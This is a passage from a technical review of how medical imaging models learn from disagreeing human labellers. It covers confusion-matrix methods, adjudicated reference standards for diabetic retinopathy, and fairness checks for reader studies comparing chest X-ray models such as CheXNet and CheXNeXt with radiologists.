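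Tanno and colleagues also trained a network to sort heart ultrasound images into six standard views, using 240,000 images labelled by six sonographers and two non-experts. The skill estimates separated the sonographers from the non-experts, and the confusion matrices showed that even sonographers often confused two particular views. The confusion-matrix network was more accurate than the other methods. However, the test used only images on which the three most experienced sonographers agreed, so it probably underrepresents the harder images, where estimating skill might matter most.

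### Outlines of lesions

A labeler who draws an outline in effect answers a yes-or-no question about every pixel. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Skin Lesion Segmentation* (2022) describes STAPLE, a widely used method that estimates a probable true outline by weighting each labeler's outline using that person's estimated sensitivity and specificity. It works much like Dawid-Skene, with pixels in place of images. STAPLE is fitted to each image separately, so it doesn't use a labeler's habits on one scan to weight their outline on the next.

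In *Disentangling Human Error from the Ground Truth in Segmentation of Medical Images* (2020), Zhang, Tanno and colleagues trained two linked networks. One predicts the true outline, while the other predicts a confusion matrix for each labeler at every pixel, so it can represent someone who draws borders too wide or overlooks small lesions.

The researchers tested the method on brain scans of patients with multiple sclerosis, using five simulated labelers who distorted the correct outlines in different ways. They measured accuracy with the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the correct outline to 1 for a perfect match.

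| Training method | All five outlines per image | One outline per image |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.48 | not applicable |
| Ordinary network on the raw outlines | not reported | 0.27 |
| STAPLE | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Two linked networks | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Linked networks given the true confusion matrices | 0.79 | not reported |

The advantage was greatest with one outline per image, which is also the cheapest way to label. The dataset had only 21 scans from five patients, and the labelers' mistakes were artificial. Zhang, Tanno and colleagues also used lung scans that four real radiologists had outlined, but the reference standard for these was not independent, because they built it by running a version of STAPLE on the radiologists' outlines.

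The gain can disappear with real labelers. *Breast Dense Tissue Segmentation with Noisy Labels* (Larroza, Pérez-Benito and colleagues, 2022) applied the linked-network idea to mammograms on which two radiologists had independently marked the dense tissue. One radiologist marked more tissue than the other in 73% of the training images, a habit that a confusion matrix should capture. The model's average Dice was 0.82, compared with 0.76 between the two radiologists, and the researchers conclude that the model performed better than the radiologists.

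However, they scored each of the model's outlines against whichever radiologist was closer. Against each radiologist separately, the model scored 0.79 and 0.80 on the main test set, where the radiologists scored 0.77 against each other. On images from another hospital, the model scored 0.68 and 0.70, and the radiologists scored 0.72. The same network without confusion matrices did about as well, with no statistically significant difference. With only two labelers, there is little evidence about which one is right.

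### Can a model be better than its biased readers?

Modelling each labeller requires a record of who labelled what, which developers don't always have. Hibi and colleagues tested a method that doesn't need this record on the child chest X-rays whose labels they had switched. They trained on 1,000 X-rays with 5% to 25% of the labels wrong. Their method penalises the network for giving different answers for two randomly flipped copies of the same X-ray, which makes it harder for the network to memorise individual wrong labels. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 without the penalty and from 0.75 to 0.84 with it.

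Hibi and colleagues conclude that the model with the penalty had a higher AUC than individual biased readers. Their ranges support this only for poor readers. For a reader who answers yes or no, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A reader who is wrong 5% of the time has an AUC of about 0.95, and one who is wrong 15% of the time has about 0.85, both higher than the best model's. The model could have surpassed only readers who were wrong at least 20% of the time. They also tuned the penalty on clean validation labels, which a developer with only biased readers would not have.

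### Keeping disagreement as information

Majority voting, Dawid-Skene and the confusion-matrix networks are all meant to find one correct answer per image. Zhang, Tanno and colleagues think labelers disagree partly because they make mistakes and partly because some images are ambiguous. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 are designed to separate these two causes.

In *Disentangling Preference and Ambiguity for Controllable Medical Lesion Segmentation*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave their network one hidden variable for the labeler's preferences and another for the image's ambiguity. The network can imitate a chosen radiologist or draw a range of plausible outlines. On MRI scans of upper-throat cancer outlined by four radiologists, its Dice score against each radiologist averaged 0.82, compared with 0.80 for two confusion-matrix methods. On lung nodules, the averages were 0.90 and 0.88,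 respectively.

These scores measure how well the network imitates radiologists, not whether the outlines are right. The lung "radiologists" are also artificial, because twelve people drew the outlines, four per image, and the researchers then ranked each image's outlines by size and assigned each rank to a virtual labeler. A network could do well on that test by learning to draw one outline in four sizes.

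For the throat data, Liu and colleagues also trained an ordinary network on each radiologist's outlines alone. The network trained on the second radiologist's outlines had a Dice score of 0.77 against that radiologist and 0.80 against the first. The network trained on the fourth radiologist's outlines also matched the first radiologist better than its own labeler. Perhaps training removed some of the second and fourth radiologists' inconsistencies, leaving outlines closer to the first radiologist's steadier style.

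Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process*, describe each labeler by two numbers, a bias μ (how readily the person marks a pixel) and a variance σ² (how inconsistent the person is). The probability that labeler a marks a pixel is

p = Φ((τ + μ_a) / √(1 + η² + σ_a²))

τ is the model's score for the pixel, η² is the uncertainty of that score, and Φ is a standard function that converts the result to a probability. Three researchers outlined the prostate on 6,644 ultrasound images, and the model estimated their biases as 0.27, −1.04 and 0.77. Leaving η² aside, these figures mean that on a pixel the model considers a coin toss, the three would mark it as prostate about 60%, 23% and 72% of the time.

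Li and colleagues then varied the bias and the variance to test their effects on the model's calibration, which is how closely its probabilities match how often it is right. Bias harmed calibration considerably more than variance did. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore gain more by training labelers to follow the same rule than by paying each one to outline the same images twice.

Other methods model disagreement between labellers without trying to settle it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2025) simulates a group decision and treats variation in outlines as dependent on both the image and the labeller. *Harmonized Feature Conditioning and Frequency-Prompt Personalization for Multi-Rater Medical Segmentation* (2026) uses one shared network to produce an outline in each expert's style, and tries to separate the experts' differences from scanner artefacts.

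Scoring can also take disagreement among labelers into account. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) recommends measures that compare a model's answers with the share of labelers who gave each answer. If 60% of doctors call a scan diseased, a simple measure could give a model 0.6 points for "diseased" and 0.4 for "healthy", whereas scoring against the majority vote would give 1 and 0. *STABLEVAL* (2026), a general method for evaluating AI systems, uses estimated confusion matrices to show which judges are strict or lenient and which items are ambiguous.

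### When most labelers share the mistake

All of these methods learn about labelers by comparing them with each other, so they cannot distinguish a mistake that most labelers share from the truth. Suppose three doctors label 1,000 scans, of which 500 are healthy, 450 show ordinary disease, and 50 show a sign of disease like S in the earlier example. All three doctors label every healthy and ordinary diseased scan correctly, but only doctor A recognises S.

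| Doctor | True sensitivity | True specificity | Dawid-Skene sensitivity | Dawid-Skene specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| B | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| C | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The majority vote labels the 50 scans with S healthy, so doctor A appears to have raised 50 false alarms in 550 healthy scans. The method therefore rates the best doctor worst and gives every scan with S zero probability of disease. Repeating the loop changes nothing, because the estimates already fit the labels perfectly. The Weighted Doctor Net would tend to make the same mistake, since it chooses weights by how well the modelled doctors predict other doctors' grades.

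Confusion matrices require the correct answer to be the most common one. In Tanno and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, every method they compared became much less accurate once the labelers' average matrix no longer met this condition. As with Menon and colleagues' guarantee, the labels alone don't show whether the condition holds, and an average over all images can hide a failure on a rare sign.

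Li and colleagues' model makes the assumption explicit through a training penalty that pushes the labelers' biases to sum to zero. The three estimated biases nearly do (0.265 − 1.042 + 0.772 = −0.005). If all three researchers drew the prostate too small, the model would take the small outline as its baseline and report only their differences from it. The reference standard might not reveal the error either, because a clinician made it by refining the majority vote of the same three researchers.

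Guan and colleagues used a better check, because the three specialists who graded the test images had not supplied any training labels. The lower error is therefore evidence that modelling each doctor brought the network closer to the specialists' judgement, and not just to the opinions of the doctors who labelled its training images.

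## Building an adjudicated reference standard for diabetic retinopathy

Guan and colleagues could evaluate the Weighted Doctor Net as well as they did only because three retina specialists had already debated each test image until they agreed on a grade. Building such a reference standard takes a lot of specialists' time, and the work on diabetic retinopathy shows the benefits most clearly.

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina. The earliest sign in a photograph is the microaneurysm, a bulge in a vessel wall that looks like a tiny red dot. Later the vessels bleed, and in the last stage, called proliferative, fragile new ones grow. The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. Screening programmes usually refer patients to an eye doctor if the grade is moderate or worse.

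The diabetic retinopathy scale grades what a doctor can see in the eye, so no biopsy can settle a disputed grade. Extra photographs can help, but graders have to read those too, and they often disagree. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) cites kappas between graders of 0.40 to 0.65.

Grading is difficult partly because one red dot can change the grade. If the dot is a microaneurysm and there is nothing else, the disease is mild, but if it is a small haemorrhage, the disease is moderate and the patient needs a referral. The English national screening scale, set out in *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, puts any microaneurysm, haemorrhage or exudate (a fatty deposit) into the same first grade, so English graders seldom need to distinguish the two kinds of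 dot.

Agreement among graders is also a poor guide to whether they are right. In *Variability in Grading Diabetic Retinopathy Using Retinal Photography*, several groups graded 200 photographs. Trainee eye doctors agreed with each other slightly more (0.655) than retina specialists did (0.628), on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. But the trainees agreed less with the study's reference answers (moderate to good) than the specialists did (good to very good).

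### The 2016 model and its majority votes

In 2016, Gulshan and colleagues published a network that detects retinopathy. According to the review *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Deep Learning in Eye Diseases*, they trained it on 128,175 photographs and tested it on two other sets, one of 9,963 photographs from 4,997 patients and one of 1,748 photographs from 874 patients. Ophthalmologists and final-year trainees had graded the training images independently. The majority decision became the reference standard, and the graders did not discuss their disagreements.

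The network shrank each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and predicted only whether the disease was moderate or worse. At that size, a microaneurysm takes up one pixel or less. A test scored against the graders' majority vote may not show how much the lost detail matters, because busy graders also overlook microaneurysms.

### How the specialists adjudicated

Krause's team, which included Gulshan, replaced the vote with adjudication for two sets of images. The procedure had five steps:

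1. Three retina specialists, ophthalmologists with further training in diseases of the retina, graded every image independently.
2. Every image on which they disagreed at all, even by one grade, went back to all three.
3. They discussed these images, partly in writing at different times and partly in live sessions. For the test images they met face to face.
4. Where the dispute was about the scale and not the photograph, they agreed on a more exact definition.
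5. They continued until all three accepted one grade.

The written scale leaves grey areas, such as whether many haemorrhages in a photograph centred on the middle of the retina indicate moderate or severe retinopathy. In the fourth step, the specialists settled on common definitions, which resolved many of their early disagreements. They said afterwards that they had been more precise than doctors usually are in everyday practice.

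They had also used different rules for macular edema, a swelling in the centre of the retina. Under the protocol, specialists were supposed to count exudates within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye), but some had counted them out to two. Adding votes from people who used the wrong distance would not have corrected the error.

The procedure can't correct a mistake that all three specialists make in their initial grades, because images they agree on from the start are never discussed. Individually, the specialists caught 74.6%, 74.4% and 82.1% of the test images that the consensus graded moderate or worse. If their misses were independent, all three would miss about 1.2% of such images, or two or three photographs in this test set. If they tend to miss the same cases, the number is larger, and it can't be estimated from the adjudicated grades.

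### What discussion added

The test set had 1,958 photographs from about 1,000 patients, of which 1,813 were fully gradable. By consensus, 210 of them showed moderate or worse diabetic retinopathy.

| Who graded | Quadratic-weighted kappa, all five grades | Sensitivity, moderate or worse | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist A | 0.82 | 74.6% | 99.1% |
| Specialist B | 0.80 | 74.4% | 99.3% |
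| Specialist C | 0.91 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| Majority vote of the three specialists | 0.91 | 88.1% | 99.4% |
| Majority vote of three ophthalmologists | 0.87 | 83.8% | 98.1% |
| Model | 0.84 | 97.1% | 92.3% |

The majority of specialists missed 25 of the 210 images, grading 22 of them as having no retinopathy. Most of these were probably oversights. Across all grades, discussion changed the majority's grade on 113 images, raising it on 97 and lowering it on 16.

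Voting did about as well as it could. Three readers with these sensitivities, making independent mistakes, would reach a majority sensitivity of about 87%, and the specialists reached 88.1%. But a vote needs two people to see a lesion. In a discussion, one person can point to it and the others can look again. Suppose each reader catches 75% of diseased images, independently, and anyone who finds a lesion always persuades the rest:

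| Readers on the panel | Majority vote catches | Discussion catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | no majority when they differ | 93.8% |
| 3 | 84.4% | 98.4% |
| 5 | 89.6% | 99.9% |

Under these assumptions, two readers who discuss a case do better than five who vote, and there is little reason to use more than three. The assumptions fail when readers tend to miss the same signs, or when a reader who reports a sign is wrong but persuasive.

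### Why the ophthalmologists erred

Three board-certified ophthalmologists who were not on the panel graded the same test images. The paper gives two different ranges for their individual sensitivities, 74.9% to 76.4% and 67.4% to 81.1%, but the same figure for their majority vote in both versions.

That vote differed from the consensus on 193 images. A retina specialist went through them and assigned a likely cause to each. The main ones were:

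| Cause | Images | Share | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed microaneurysm | 69 | 36% | Ophthalmologists graded too low on 63 |
| Artefact (a mark from the camera) mistaken for disease, or the reverse | 39 | 20% | Too high on 33 |
| Haemorrhage or microaneurysm | 30 | 16% | About even |
| Extent of the lesions | 26 | 13% | Too high on 17 |
| Haemorrhage or something else | 19 | 10% | Too low on 15 |

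The two most common causes would affect a model's training differently. Graders overlook a tiny dot partly through inattention, so much of that error should be random and training should remove it, unless some dots are so faint that nearly everyone misses them. Artefacts are a worse problem because, as Krause and colleagues explain, they often come from a flaw in the lens or a speck of dust, so the same mark recurs in many photographs and causes the same dispute each time. A grader who mistakes the mark for a microaneurysm will do so repeatedly, and a network can learn the same mistake because the mark is visible in the image.

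### The model reached parity

Krause and colleagues trained their network on 1,665,151 photographs from 238,610 people. Graders at EyePACS, an American screening service, had labelled most of the images, and the ophthalmologists from the 2016 work had labelled a smaller number. The network learned to predict each group's grade as a separate output, much as the Weighted Doctor Net does for individual doctors. EyePACS graders look at three photographs of an eye together and give one grade, which Krause's team copied to all three, so some photographs carry a grade based on a lesion outside the frame.

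The team did not train the network directly on any of the adjudicated images. They used 3,737 of them for tuning, which means choosing settings such as the input resolution, the learning rate and the type of network. That is about 0.2% of the number of images used for training.

On the test set, the model's kappa against the consensus was 0.84. Individual ophthalmologists scored 0.80 to 0.84 and specialists 0.80 to 0.91 (the paper's text says 0.82 to 0.91, but its table has one specialist at 0.80). The model was therefore on par with individual doctors, as Krause and colleagues also say. The majority vote of three ophthalmologists was closer to the consensus than the model was.

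The model's sensitivity was 97.1%, but most of its advantage over the specialists came from a low cut-off. It missed 6 of the 210 positive images and raised 123 false alarms on the 1,603 negative ones, compared with 10 for the specialists' majority decision. The consensus grade was mild for 75 of the 123, so most of the false alarms were one grade below the threshold. When the team compared full curves of sensitivity against specificity at four levels of severity, the model again performed about as well as individual doctors.

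The comparison favours the specialists by an amount the study can't measure, because they were scored against a consensus they had helped to make, and each had accepted the final grade after arguing for their own. The ophthalmologists were at a disadvantage because they had no part in sharpening the definitions the panel used to judge them. The model's settings had been tuned on grades from the same adjudication procedure, which may have helped it a little.

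### The earlier model's score

Krause and colleagues also tested the 2016 model against the adjudicated standard, but they reported three different AUCs for moderate or worse disease. The AUC is 0.942 in the text of the 2017 paper, 0.930 in one of its tables, and 0.934 in the abstract of the 2018 journal version, *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards*. The new model's AUC is 0.986 in all three places, so the improvement was between 0.044 and 0.056.

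The adjudicated tuning images don't account for all of the improvement, because the new model also had 13 times as many training images, a newer type of network, and photographs at 779 by 779 pixels, in which a microaneurysm covers about seven pixels instead of one.

Adjudication made the improvement from sharper images easier to see. For detecting mild or worse disease, which often depends on whether there is a microaneurysm, sharper input raised the AUC by only about 0.01 when measured against the specialists' majority vote. Against the adjudicated grades, it rose from 0.952 to 0.984. A developer tuning on majority votes might have concluded that larger images weren't worth the extra computation. The adjudicated grades also gave narrower confidence intervals, which made it easier to tell whether a change to the model had helped. Increasing the resolution beyond about 450 by 450 pixels brought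 little further improvement.

### Remote panels and checklists

Adjudicating in person is expensive, and specialists in a room may defer to the most senior or the loudest. In *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019) tested a cheaper, remote method. Five panels of three retina specialists adjudicated the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, and the other four used an online tool that passed each disputed image from one specialist to the next until they agreed. Two of those four also filled in a checklist of the features they saw.

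The remote panels' agreement with the in-person panel, measured by quadratic-weighted kappa, was 0.948 and 0.943 without the checklist, and 0.921 and 0.963 with it. Meeting face to face seems to make little difference to the grades. The checklist didn't clearly change the grades either, but panels that used it settled their disputes in significantly fewer rounds, perhaps because graders who disagree about whether a case is "moderate" can see that one of them has marked a haemorrhage and the other hasn't.

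These kappas are high, even for a measure that penalises one-grade differences only lightly. They show that a different panel of retina specialists would produce nearly the same standard, which is a strong reason to trust it as the profession's judgement. But five panels trained in the same way could still make the same errors.

Remote work also lets readers stay anonymous. Duggan and colleagues had two separate panels of three radiologists read each chest X-ray. Each panel discussed its disagreements on a website that hid the readers' names, so a newly qualified reader could contradict a senior one without knowing it.

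### Where discussion doesn't help

Duggan and colleagues' two panels never communicated with each other, so the study shows whether discussion within a panel brings its answers closer to those of another panel. The table gives the agreement between panels (Krippendorff's alpha) for three ways of combining three readings into one answer.

| Finding | Main source of dispute | Majority vote | Present if any reader says so | Discussion |
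|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | One reader overlooks it | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | Where to draw the line | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Pulmonary edema | Where to draw the line | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Airspace opacity | What to call it | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Nodule | All three | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Pneumothorax | Subtle cases | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Readers resolve disagreements about fractures the same way they resolve those about microaneurysms. The panel whose discussions the researchers traced in detail always labelled a disputed fracture "present", because readers who had overlooked it accepted it once someone pointed it out. For such findings, counting one as present if any reader reports it gives the same benefit without a discussion.

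With a nodule or an airspace opacity, panelists may all see the same grey patch but disagree about what it is. Discussion then produces agreement within each panel without bringing the two panels closer together. In one case of suspected pneumothorax, one panel agreed after discussion that it was present and the other that it was absent. One panel also reported disease more readily than the other on five of the six findings.

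Most disputes (88%) ended within two rounds, but a panel that agrees quickly may still have settled on a local habit. When readers disagree about what to call a finding, Duggan and colleagues suggest looking for data from another kind of scan. When they disagree about where to set a threshold, the advice is to fix it in writing beforehand. Sometimes a measurement is enough to settle a dispute. A reader who was outvoted on an enlarged heart persuaded the others by measuring the heart's width against the chest's.

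### The nationwide comparison in Thailand

Krause's three ophthalmologists and three specialists were a small group, and none was doing routine work. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) applies the same model to Thailand's national screening programme. Thailand has about 1,500 ophthalmologists for 4.5 million people with diabetes, fewer than half of whom were being screened each year.

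The team drew 7,517 patients at random from a national registry, and 25,326 of their photographs remained after exclusions. They compared the model with 13 graders from the programme, one for each health region: seven ophthalmologists, five nurses and a technician, all with at least two years' experience.

New retina specialists from Thailand, India and the United States set the reference standard. Two of them graded each image independently, then took turns revising their grades after seeing each other's grades and comments. If they still disagreed after three turns each, a senior specialist decided. This guarantees a grade for every image, but the standard for the hardest images is one person's opinion.

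The panel couldn't adjudicate all 25,000 photographs, so it graded those on which the model and the regional grader disagreed and at least one of them had graded the disease as moderate or worse, plus a random 5% of the rest. Outside that sample, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues counted any answer the model and the grader shared as correct, even if both had missed disease. They recognized this problem and used the random sample to estimate what full adjudication would have shown.

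| Moderate or worse disease | Regional graders | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, shared answers taken as correct | 73.4% | 96.8% |
| Sensitivity, adjusted | 61.1% | 86.2% |
| Specificity, shared answers taken as correct | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| Specificity, adjusted | 95.9% | 93.4% |

After the adjustment, the model's miss rate for referable disease rises from 3% to about 14%. Most of the increase is disease that both the model and the human graders had overlooked, which a comparison between the two can't detect. Each sampled photograph stands for about 20 others, so a few changed grades would move the adjusted figures noticeably. But the model's lead over the graders in sensitivity stayed at around 25 percentage points.

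This is better evidence of a model surpassing people than anything in Krause's own test, because it compares the model with the people whose work it might replace. The regional graders' sensitivities ranged from 41% to 91%. In one region the grader's sensitivity was slightly higher than the model's, but the difference could easily be chance. In nearly all the others, the model's was significantly higher. The errors also mattered clinically, as regional graders failed to refer 56 of 398 images with proliferative disease. The model failed to refer 18, most of which showed old scar tissue or laser scars.

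Two features of the design favoured the model. The panel tended to label ambiguous images as showing disease, as one should in screening, and the model flagged disease more often than the graders did. The study also excluded patients with other retinal diseases. Many of the researchers worked for Google, which built the model.

### From archives to clinics

The Thai photographs came from hospital archives, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues call for prospective studies of how such a model changes a clinic's work and its patients' health. One obstacle to using the model in a clinic is that the clinic must still care for patients whose photographs can't be graded. The study excluded 4,595 of 29,943 images, about 15%, because the model, the grader or both classed them as ungradable.

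Studies of IDx-DR, a screening system that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised to work without a doctor reading the image, test the whole screening procedure, including the camera and the pupil-dilating drops. *Diabetic Retinopathy Telemedicine Outcomes With Artificial Intelligence-Based Image Analysis* follows 1,052 consecutive patients whom one institution screened in primary care over 18 months. If the first photographs were ungradable, staff dilated the patient's pupils, took new photographs and ran the system again. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* compares the same device with remote human reading over two and a half years. These studies are more useful to a clinic than Krause's test, but less useful for deciding whether the model reads a given photograph better than a specialist would.

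The reference standards behind accuracy claims also vary widely. *Test accuracy of artificial intelligence-based grading of fundus images*, a systematic review, lists six evaluations from China, Chile and Spain, with reference standards ranging from a single ophthalmologist to four retina specialists who resolved their differences by discussion. A sensitivity of 90% against one ophthalmologist is not equivalent to 90% against an adjudicating panel. None of the six evaluations compared the software with human graders, and only one appears to have been prospective.

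### Standards that drop the hard images

Adjudication takes more work than other methods, and many teams use a simpler one. For *Performance of a Support Vector Machine Learning Tool for Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy*, three consultants graded 1,001 eyes. The team used the majority grade and discarded any eye on which all three differed. *The Clinical Influence after Implementation of Convolutional Neural Network-Based Software*, a study of software in primary care, included only images with two matching grades. Both rules remove the photographs that doctors find hardest to grade, which are also the ones most likely to separate a good model from an ordinary one.

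*Feasibility and patient acceptability of a novel artificial intelligence-based screening model* describes a grading process in which each photograph went to one ophthalmologist after another, from a pool of 21, until three of them gave the same grade. Images that graders disagreed on therefore received more than three readings. The final grade is still a vote, so a lesion that most graders overlook will usually be missed.

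In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) compared three ways of grading 129 eyes on a 12-step scale for clinical trials. In the first, two experienced readers graded each eye and a senior reader settled any differences. The second took the majority vote of three or more readers, and the third used a single reader. The team ran each method twice from start to finish to see whether it gave the same grades.

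All three methods had weighted kappas above 0.8, and the majority vote had the highest. But the vote left 11% of eyes ungradable, against 1.5% for the other two methods, and excluding the difficult eyes probably raised its kappa. Domalpally and colleagues recommend two readers with senior arbitration as the standard for diabetic retinopathy. However, they measured repeatability, and a senior reader with a consistent bias would score well on that.

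### When the answer stays uncertain

Experts sometimes still disagree about a photograph after examining it carefully and discussing it. An adjudication procedure that must end in one grade hides this disagreement, which can make a model look better than doctors.

Suppose 55% of doctors would call each image in a set "diseased" and 45% would call it "healthy", however long they looked. Scored against the majority answer, a typical doctor is right 55% of the time, while a model that has learned to give the more common answer is right 100% of the time. The model outperforms the doctors by 45 points even though it has learned nothing about the eye that they don't know. If the evaluator instead scores each answer by the share of doctors who would give it, the model gets 0.55 and the typical doctor 0.505 (0.55² + 0.45²), so the model's lead falls to 4.5 points.

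*The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that an expert scored against a majority label can almost never score highly unless the answers are fairly certain. Where the answers are very uncertain, an expert may score no better than someone answering at random. The paper cites Stutz and colleagues among those who have demonstrated such problems in practice. They studied photographs of skin conditions, for which a dermatologist often gives a short list of possible diagnoses. For each photograph, they kept a range of plausible answers, each with a probability, and accounted for that uncertainty when scoring the model.

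An evaluator can combine this with adjudication. *STABLEVAL* recommends using its estimates of each item's ambiguity to decide where to collect more data. For retinal photographs, that could mean sending the ambiguous ones to a panel first and keeping a spread of answers only for those the panel can't settle. The panel would then correct the grade where someone had missed a microaneurysm, and a photograph on the border between moderate and severe would keep both grades.

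Uncertain answers also make it harder to compare a model with the doctors who set the standard. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) uses a leave-one-out comparison, in which the doctor being scored has no part in the reference. With three dermatologists, each is scored against a standard built from the other two, and the model should be scored against that same standard. This removes the advantage that Krause's specialists had. The method works only with grades that doctors gave before any discussion, because every doctor has influenced the consensus.

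An adjudicated reference standard also needs a record of which grader gave which diagnosis. The public release of the skin images had 318 cases that all three dermatologists had judged gradable, but it did not neatly separate the diagnoses by dermatologist. The researchers had to reconstruct the three lists and could do so validly for only 78 cases. Those 78 were harder than the 240 they left out, with more diagnoses per case and less confident dermatologists, so the scores of both the models and the doctors may not apply to ordinary patients.

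## Comparing the model with human readers on chest X-rays

The specialists who graded retinal photographs used a five-step scale and could often settle a dispute by pointing to one lesion. Chest X-ray readers look for a dozen or more findings in each image, some with overlapping names, and panels of radiologists can still disagree after discussion. Researchers have nevertheless claimed since 2017 that models read chest X-rays as well as radiologists, or better. They base the claim on reader studies, in which a model and several doctors interpret the same test images.

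### Six checks for a fair comparison

The model and the radiologists should get the same images and information. In a hospital, a radiologist usually knows why the patient needed the X-ray and can look at earlier X-rays. Most models can't use either, so reader studies tend to withhold both from the radiologists too. This makes the comparison even, but the radiologists then have less information than usual.

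The readers should have no part in setting the reference standard, or they gain the advantage that Krause's specialists had.

Disease should be about as common in the test set as in the clinic, or the researchers should correct for the difference. Many findings are rare, so researchers often add extra positive cases, which makes a model's alarms look more reliable than they would be in the clinic. For a model with 75% sensitivity and 91% specificity, 53% of alarms are right when 12% of the test patients have the finding, but only 8% are right when 1% of the clinic's patients have it.

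The developer should choose the model's cut-off before the test, using other images. Anyone who chooses it after seeing the test results can pick the value that happens to give the best results.

A reader who answers yes or no has one sensitivity and one specificity, which plot as a single point. The researcher should check whether the model's curve passes above each reader's point. Averaging the readers first can understate their performance. Suppose a strict reader has 60% sensitivity and 95% specificity, and a lenient reader has 90% and 65%. Both points lie on the model's curve, which also passes through 80% sensitivity at 80% specificity. The readers' average is 75% sensitivity at 80% specificity, so the model appears five percentage points more sensitive than the readers, although it only matches each of them.

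Researchers who test many findings should demand stronger evidence for each. If no real differences exist, 14 independent tests at the usual 5% level still have a 51% chance of producing at least one significant result.

Four comparisons from 2017 to 2019 pass these checks to different degrees. *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) tested a model for pneumonia. *Deep learning for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2018) tested its successor, CheXNeXt, on 14 findings. Irvin and colleagues compared their CheXpert model with radiologists on five findings, and *Chest Radiograph Interpretation with Deep Learning Models* (Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues, 2019) did the same on four.

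| Check | CheXNet | CheXNeXt | CheXpert | Majkowska and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same images and information | Yes, frontal view without history | Yes, but readers had sharper images | Yes, without history | Yes, images only |
| Readers outside the panel | There was no panel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Realistic disease frequency | Random split | No, at least 50 cases of each finding | Yes, random patients | Yes for one test set, by weighting |
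| Cut-off fixed in advance | Unclear | Yes | No, only the curve | Matched to the readers' specificity |
| Readers' points against the model's curve | No | Partly, through a fitted curve | Yes | Yes |
| Correction for many findings | Only one finding | Yes | No significance tests | Claimed only to equal radiologists |

### CheXNet had no reference standard

CheXNet was trained on ChestX-ray14, whose labels came from a program that searched radiology reports for disease names. For the test, four Stanford radiologists with 4 to 28 years of experience labelled 420 X-rays. They and the model were given only the frontal view, although Rajpurkar and colleagues cite evidence that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses also need a side view.

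The CheXNet researchers scored each radiologist's answers against those of the other three and the model, and the model's answers against those of all four radiologists, without deciding which answers were correct. Each result is the average of four F1 scores. The radiologists got 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, an average of 0.387. CheXNet got 0.435, which was higher than the average and three of the four radiologists. Its lead over the average was statistically significant, but the researchers resampled only the images, so the result applies only to these four radiologists.

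Scoring the radiologists against the model as well as each other raised their average F1, though it looks unfair. F1 is the same whichever of two labelers is treated as correct, so the radiologists' agreement with each other can be calculated from the published averages. Their F1 against each other averaged about 0.37, compared with 0.435 against the model.

CheXNet agreed with the radiologists more than they agreed with each other, as expected if the model had averaged out random errors. Suppose each reader gives the profession's usual answer on a random 80% of images and the opposite answer on the rest. Two readers then agree on 68% of images, while a model that always gives the usual answer agrees with each of them on 80%. The usual answer may still be wrong, especially for pneumonia, which doctors diagnose partly from fever and cough.

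F1 also depends on how readily a reader reports disease. A program that always answers "pneumonia" has an F1 of 0.46, higher than CheXNet's, when scored against a radiologist who sees pneumonia on 30% of images, and 0.33 against one who sees it on 20%. Rajpurkar and colleagues don't say how often the radiologists or the model found pneumonia, so part of the model's lead could come from a difference in how readily they diagnose it.

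### CheXNeXt on 14 findings

For CheXNeXt, three radiologists who specialise in the heart and lungs independently labelled a test set of 420 X-rays, and their majority vote became the reference standard. The readers were six board-certified radiologists and three senior trainees. Each reader answered only yes or no, which gave a single point per reader, so Rajpurkar and colleagues fitted a curve through the nine points to estimate an AUC for the group. They assumed the curve was symmetrical and concede that the comparison is imperfect.

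The team used 99.6% confidence intervals instead of the usual 95% to correct for 14 tests. A difference counts as significant only if the interval excludes zero. The table shows 8 of the 14 findings.

| Finding | Radiologists' AUC | CheXNeXt's AUC | Interval for the model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.808 | 0.862 | 0.003 to 0.101 |
| Consolidation | 0.841 | 0.893 | −0.001 to 0.101 |
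| Pneumonia | 0.823 | 0.851 | −0.087 to 0.125 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.940 | 0.944 | −0.040 to 0.051 |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | 0.897 | 0.806 | −0.198 to 0.016 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.888 | 0.831 | −0.113 to −0.007 |
| Emphysema | 0.911 | 0.704 | −0.508 to −0.003 |
| Hernia | 0.985 | 0.851 | −0.236 to −0.055 |

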